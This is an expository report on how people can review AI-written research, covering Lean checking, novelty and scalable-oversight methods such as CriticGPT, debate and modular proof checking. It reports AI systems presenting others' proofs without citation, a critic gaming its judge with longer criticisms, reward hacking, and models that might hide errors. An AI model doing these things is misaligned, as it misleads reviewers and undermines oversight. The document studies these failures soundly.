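*What the Machine Invented* (2026) searched 38 families of results in the October release for new mathematical methods. It recommends matching the documentation to the Lean files theorem by theorem, then compiling the files and checking them independently. It also warns against mistaking the proof of a companion result for the proof of a family's headline claim. For example, a manuscript might announce a theorem for all dimensions when the attached Lean file proves it only for dimension three. The file is valid, but a hurried reader may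 think it verifies the whole manuscript.

A Lean proof can similarly differ from the printed one. If the manuscript has "less than" where the Lean file has "greater than", the theorem still holds, but the printed argument is wrong. Someone still has to read the manuscript, because such an error could mislead anyone who builds on the argument.

### Whether a result is new

A correct proof may repeat someone else's work. In February, First Proof's organisers tried two public models, and both solved problem 10 with a published technique that the problem's author had not used. Neither cited the source. In Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the problem's author recalls becoming suspicious only because the two solutions were so alike, and then having to track down the source alone. If there had been only one solution, the technique might have passed for an original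 idea.

In June, three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two did not cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the proof. Some passages followed Schwartz almost line by line and kept his labels. Referees who knew the paper recognised it at once. A Lean kernel would have accepted the copied argument, because Lean does not check originality.

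A search that finds no earlier work doesn't show that none exists, and the same is true of a search for security holes in a program. *What the Machine Invented* bases its judgments of novelty on incomplete searches of the literature, so it asks experts to review those judgments.

### Whether a result matters

Judging a result's importance is closer to the psychiatrists' task than to checking a proof. Leech and colleagues note that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that ranking. Mathematicians may reasonably disagree with it and with one another. Some value a theorem because other work depends on it, and others because its proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

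First Proof does not try to measure whether AI systems can find good conjectures and definitions. Its organisers say this matters at least as much as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Their referees did comment on ideas, and one noted that ChatGPT's correct proof of problem 6 followed the human strategy but left out the concepts behind it. A reader could confirm each line of such a proof and gain little insight.

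### Research questions close to the reviewer's own

Outside mathematics there is usually no proof-checking kernel, so reviewers have to rely on what they know. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions from two pieces of unpublished AI research and asked the original authors to judge the answers, and they rejected both.

They were unusually well placed to do so because they had spent a long time on the same question, knew which approaches fail, and had their own answer for comparison. First Proof's referees had similar advantages, since the people who wrote the problems had suggested these referees and human solutions existed. In both cases, experts found serious faults in work that AI systems had presented as finished. This is good evidence that people can judge AI-written research when it is close to their own.

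However, two rejections cannot show how accurately the authors judged. A reviewer who rejected everything would also have rejected both answers, and researchers may be hard on approaches that differ from their own. A stronger test would mix the AI systems' answers with answers from other human researchers, hide who wrote which, and include some answers with known errors.

Most of the October manuscripts are harder to referee because they answer questions that were still open, so referees cannot consult anyone who had already solved the problem. The closest expert may have spent years on approaches that failed, and the new proof may use none of them.

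## Review with help from AI: critics, debate and step-by-step checking

The first referee of a new proof has no human solution to compare it with, but can ask an AI system to look for mistakes. There are three main ways for AI to help a reviewer:

| Method | What the AI does | What it assumes | Limits it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Points out possible errors, which a person confirms or dismisses | People can recognise an error once somebody points to it | Cost, competence |
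| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers before a judge | A false answer is harder to defend than to refute | Persuadability, competence |
| Step-by-step checking | Splits the work into claims that a reviewer can judge separately | If every claim is right and the claims fit together, the whole is right | Cost, competence |

Critics, debate and step-by-step checking belong to a field that researchers call scalable oversight, because they hope it will let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. None of these methods settles a disagreement over standards. An AI critic can point out that a chatbot's reply lacks a warning, but it can't resolve whether the reply needed one.

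### CriticGPT

ChatGPT wrote a function that was meant to open files only if they were in a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code, flagged that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer who had not thought of this can confirm it in a minute, because "/safedir-private" also starts with "/safedir".

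McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on code in which contractors had planted bugs. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the code, and because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded thorough. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

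CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers fell short mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and only then because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. On naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. (The paper's abstract describes this as a comparison with human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes it as a comparison with ChatGPT's.)

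CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and reviewers sometimes made mistakes after reading these false reports. Longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing one with a formula that gave more or less credit for each extra complaint.

In another test, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments but added them less often. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, so the reviewers contributed mainly by removing false alarms. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided reviewers more than 60% of the time, but this doesn't show that the teams caught more bugs, and the contractors may have overrated longer critiques.

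### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company has 100 AI-written programs, 20 of which contain one serious bug each. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each program finds half the bugs. An AI critic correctly flags 16 of the 20 faulty programs, but also reports an imaginary bug in 24 of the 80 sound ones. The reviewer needs 15 minutes to investigate each flag, confirms 15 of the 16 real bugs and wrongly accepts two of the 24 imaginary ones.

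| | Read everything | Read everything and check flags | Check flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 10 | 17 | 15 |
| Sound programs rejected | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer's time | 50 hours | 60 hours | 10 hours |
| Time per bug found | 5 hours | 3.5 hours | 40 minutes |

(The middle column assumes that the reviewer also finds two of the four bugs that the critic missed.)

Using the critic in a full review adds ten hours, six of them spent on bugs that don't exist. Checking only the critic's flags saves 40 hours and still finds more bugs than reading every program without the critic. But nobody reads the 60 unflagged programs, four of which have a bug.

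If only two programs in 100 had a bug, the same critic would flag about 1.6 real bugs and 29 false ones. The reviewer would spend almost eight hours checking these flags to confirm 1.5 bugs. This is still faster than reading all 100 programs, but a reviewer who finds that 19 out of 20 flags are wrong may stop investigating them properly. The critic's value therefore depends on how common bugs are as well as how many it catches.

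### How much of the critic's work should the reviewer see?

An AI critic can give reviewers its evidence, its reasoning or just a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested these options at Google DeepMind. Reviewers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The critic searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

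The checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of unaided reviewers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the reviewers' majority. Using the human verdicts for these 280 and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave individual reviewers different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, reviewers scored 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no clear harm. Reviewers who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided reviewers when it was wrong.

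When several reviewers saw the evidence and voted, their majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, 24 points better than the checker. Because these sentences make up 14.6% of the total, the improvement adds about 3.5 points overall, for a combined accuracy of 91.3%.

Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided reviewers scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

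*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help people who can see the answer from an AI system that is usually right. The practical advice is to show reviewers the quotation before the verdict, or instead of it.

### Debate

A critic may miss an error or invent one. In debate, a second model challenges the first, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because an opponent could expose a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

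Debate made human judges more accurate in two early experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without the story or a debate.

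These experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. If one debater claims that the butler left at noon, the other can quote the sentence in which he serves dinner. A mathematician who referees an AI-written proof can already see every line but may not recognise which one is wrong. Pointing out that line helps only if the mathematician can then see why it is wrong.

Debate has done less well without this information gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each wrote three short arguments, and human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with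 a single adviser.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be random variation. A reviewer who is right 58% of the time is also of little use alone. When judges voted in small groups, with confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate did not improve on the verdicts people had already reached.

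Judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in only 28% of verdicts, but 75% of those verdicts were right. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the others to an expert.

### Can a judge still be swayed?

Debate lets both sides try to persuade the judge, so it protects the judge only if the better-supported side benefits more. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to use more words, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

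The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect. But a developer who trains models to win debates would also select for arguments that persuade judges.

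Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this gap. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, in which reviewers saw one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". The debate didn't help reviewers when the checker was right or hurt them when the checker was wrong, possibly because they ignored both arguments.

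### Arguing against one's own belief

A debater can argue sincerely for a false answer, so the outcome of a debate may depend on what the debaters believe as well as on which side is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, treated a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they reworded the question. Four models then debated 145 questions of ethics and opinion, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

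All four models won more often when they argued for their own position. Supporters of debate would hope for this if models usually believe true things. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it tended to rate arguments as clearer and more relevant when the model that wrote them was arguing against its own position. A reviewer who rewards well-written arguments might therefore reward the insincere ones.

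Sincere arguments may also have won because the judge shared the debaters' opinions, whether or not sincerity made the arguments more persuasive. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether sincerity helps a judge find the truth.

### Debate as a training method

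In the studies described so far, the models had not learned from the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The model both wrote solutions and argued against them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six of the eight votes approved a solution, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the criticism earned 0.25.

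When the model trained without a critic, the judge approved more and more wrong solutions, and the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline is more valuable than the higher peak, because a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop training.

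The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, but acknowledge that some real errors take longer to explain. They did not test human judges, who might resist or fall for different tricks.

### Obfuscated arguments

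Even an honest debater may be unable to locate the flaw in a false argument, but can do so if the intermediate results can be checked. Suppose an AI system presents a calculation of 1,024 lines, each giving a running total, with a mistake in one line. An opponent who has redone the calculation can say whether the total at line 512 is right. If it is, the mistake comes later. Otherwise, it is on that line or an earlier one. Each check halves the number of lines left to search, so after ten checks one line remains, and the judge can check it without reading the others.

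Suppose instead that the AI system presents a proof of 1,024 steps. One step is false, but every step looks plausible and neither debater knows which one is wrong. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, but cannot say whether the claim at step 512 is true, so the halving method does not work. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, there is about a 10% chance of including the false one, and the judge might not recognise it anyway.

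In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a debater presents a long, false proof, and the opponent can't locate the mistake. The opponent can say only that there must be one somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct proof. If the judge accepts that objection, no long proof can win, and if the judge rejects it, the false proof wins.

A model could generate many long arguments for a false conclusion, and training would favour those that opponents failed to refute, even if nobody planted a flaw deliberately. A long argument can be likely to contain an error even when each step looks safe. If every step had a 99.9% chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance that all 1,024 steps were right would be only about 36%.

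Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof requires the answer to be stable, roughly meaning that it must not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

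### Splitting a proof into parts

Another approach is to make the author's argument easier to check before anyone looks for errors. A Lean proof does this completely, but many areas of research mathematics still lack the definitions that Lean would need. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use ordinary language but borrow the strict structure of a formal proof:

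1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. Each module also names the other modules it relies on.
2. A model compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects differences.
3. A model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
4. Another model reads all the objections and decides which are serious enough to count.

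One proof for a competition problem first showed that a set of numbers S could not contain both a number and its negative. It later treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. A reader could easily miss the change in a long proof, but in a module the premise and the conclusion are next to each other.

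Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on solutions from First Proof's June batch. They left out one system whose proofs had many errors, and kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. The referees had identified 24 separate errors. GPT-5.5 checked each solution in modules and, for comparison, as a whole:

| | Errors found | Objections that matched a referee's |
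|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 54% | 76% |
| Modules | 66% | 77% |

With the modules, GPT-5.5 found about 16 of the 24 errors instead of 13. That difference could be chance, although the method also did better on a larger set of research papers with known errors. Repeating the check raised the share of errors found to 71%, whereas rereading the whole proof added almost nothing. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees', so the results may be biased in its favor. The test included only three correct proofs, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would reject correct ones.

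False alarms can build up when a proof has many parts. If a checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound modules, a correct proof with 50 modules has a 64% chance of drawing at least one objection. Step 4 is meant to filter out trivial or mistaken objections. Extra detail can also cause false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 AI judgements of whether work followed the rules, and found that long records of how the work was done made some AI reviewers reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors.

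No people checked the modules in these tests. A mathematician could check them, and might need to understand only one at a time, but nobody has measured how much time that would save or how many errors people would catch.

### When the parts do not fit together

Suppose an AI system plans a bakery's Saturday deliveries. In one part of the plan, the van goes to a wedding at ten o'clock, and in another it goes to a market at the same time. Each delivery is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer will miss the mistake unless they compare the two.

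Pseudo-formalisation catches some errors of this kind, because each module has to include a statement of what it relies on. If module A relies on B and B relies on A, the loop is visible in the list of connections. For the First Proof solutions, a model also checked that the final theorem was the one in the question.

Other mistakes can still get through. If a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero, every module may be correct even though the proof is incomplete, so somebody has to check that the modules cover all the cases. The rewriting can hide errors too. A model that turns a vague sentence into a precise premise may repair the gap without anyone noticing, and the checker then approves an argument that the author never made. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in CriticGPT, which learned to find errors in one place rather than errors spread across an answer.

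A reviewer can reduce the risk by also reading the work from start to finish, but this loses some of the time saved. It is quicker to read only each module's premises and conclusions, in order, and leave the arguments inside the modules to someone else.

### Who checks the helper?

One objection to all three methods is that they are circular. A person who needs AI to judge a program seems unable to judge the AI's help either, and adding another AI system to check the first only moves the problem. The objection is weaker when the helper points to a particular error, because the reviewer can often confirm it independently, as with "/safedir-private". It is strongest when the helper finds nothing, because the reviewer then has nothing to confirm.

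Reviewers can test an AI helper with planted errors without having to judge its reasoning. If a critic finds all 100 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that type is probably below 3%. As with human reviewers, that figure may not hold for errors that a model is trying to hide. CriticGPT also learned mainly from planted bugs, so its success on similar bugs is weaker evidence that it would catch mistakes nobody thought to plant.

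Using independent models can also help, because one may catch what another misses, but models from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confident but disagreed with the reference answer. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, matched that judge's. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but the three models clearly did not provide separate safeguards.

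Greater variety seems to help. When Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss a debate, a panel of different models with different assigned backgrounds improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. A panel of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. A developer can test whether two models make mistakes independently by counting how often both miss the same planted error.

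A helper also does not have to be as capable as the system it checks. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak model can give useful criticism even when it could not reliably judge the answer, provided that the criticism is not misleading. A developer might prefer an older model with a long record of honest work to a newer one that is better at finding mistakes but also better at hiding them. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites an experiment by Engels and colleagues with four oversight games. Debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

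The most direct way to find out whether an AI helper improves review is to test the reviewer and helper together on problems with known answers. In sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system to judge work, and experts then mark their verdicts. If assisted non-experts approve 10% of wrong answers and unassisted ones approve 40%, the help is worth having, even if nobody can explain why the AI system gave it. The experts play no part in the original verdicts, so their marks are an independent check on the AI system's help.

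Sandwiching works only where there are experts who can check the answers. A developer who wants to use the same method on harder problems has to assume that the AI helper will fail in similar ways and about as often. The developer could test that assumption by recording verdicts on problems that nobody can yet solve, then grading those verdicts when somebody proves the answer.
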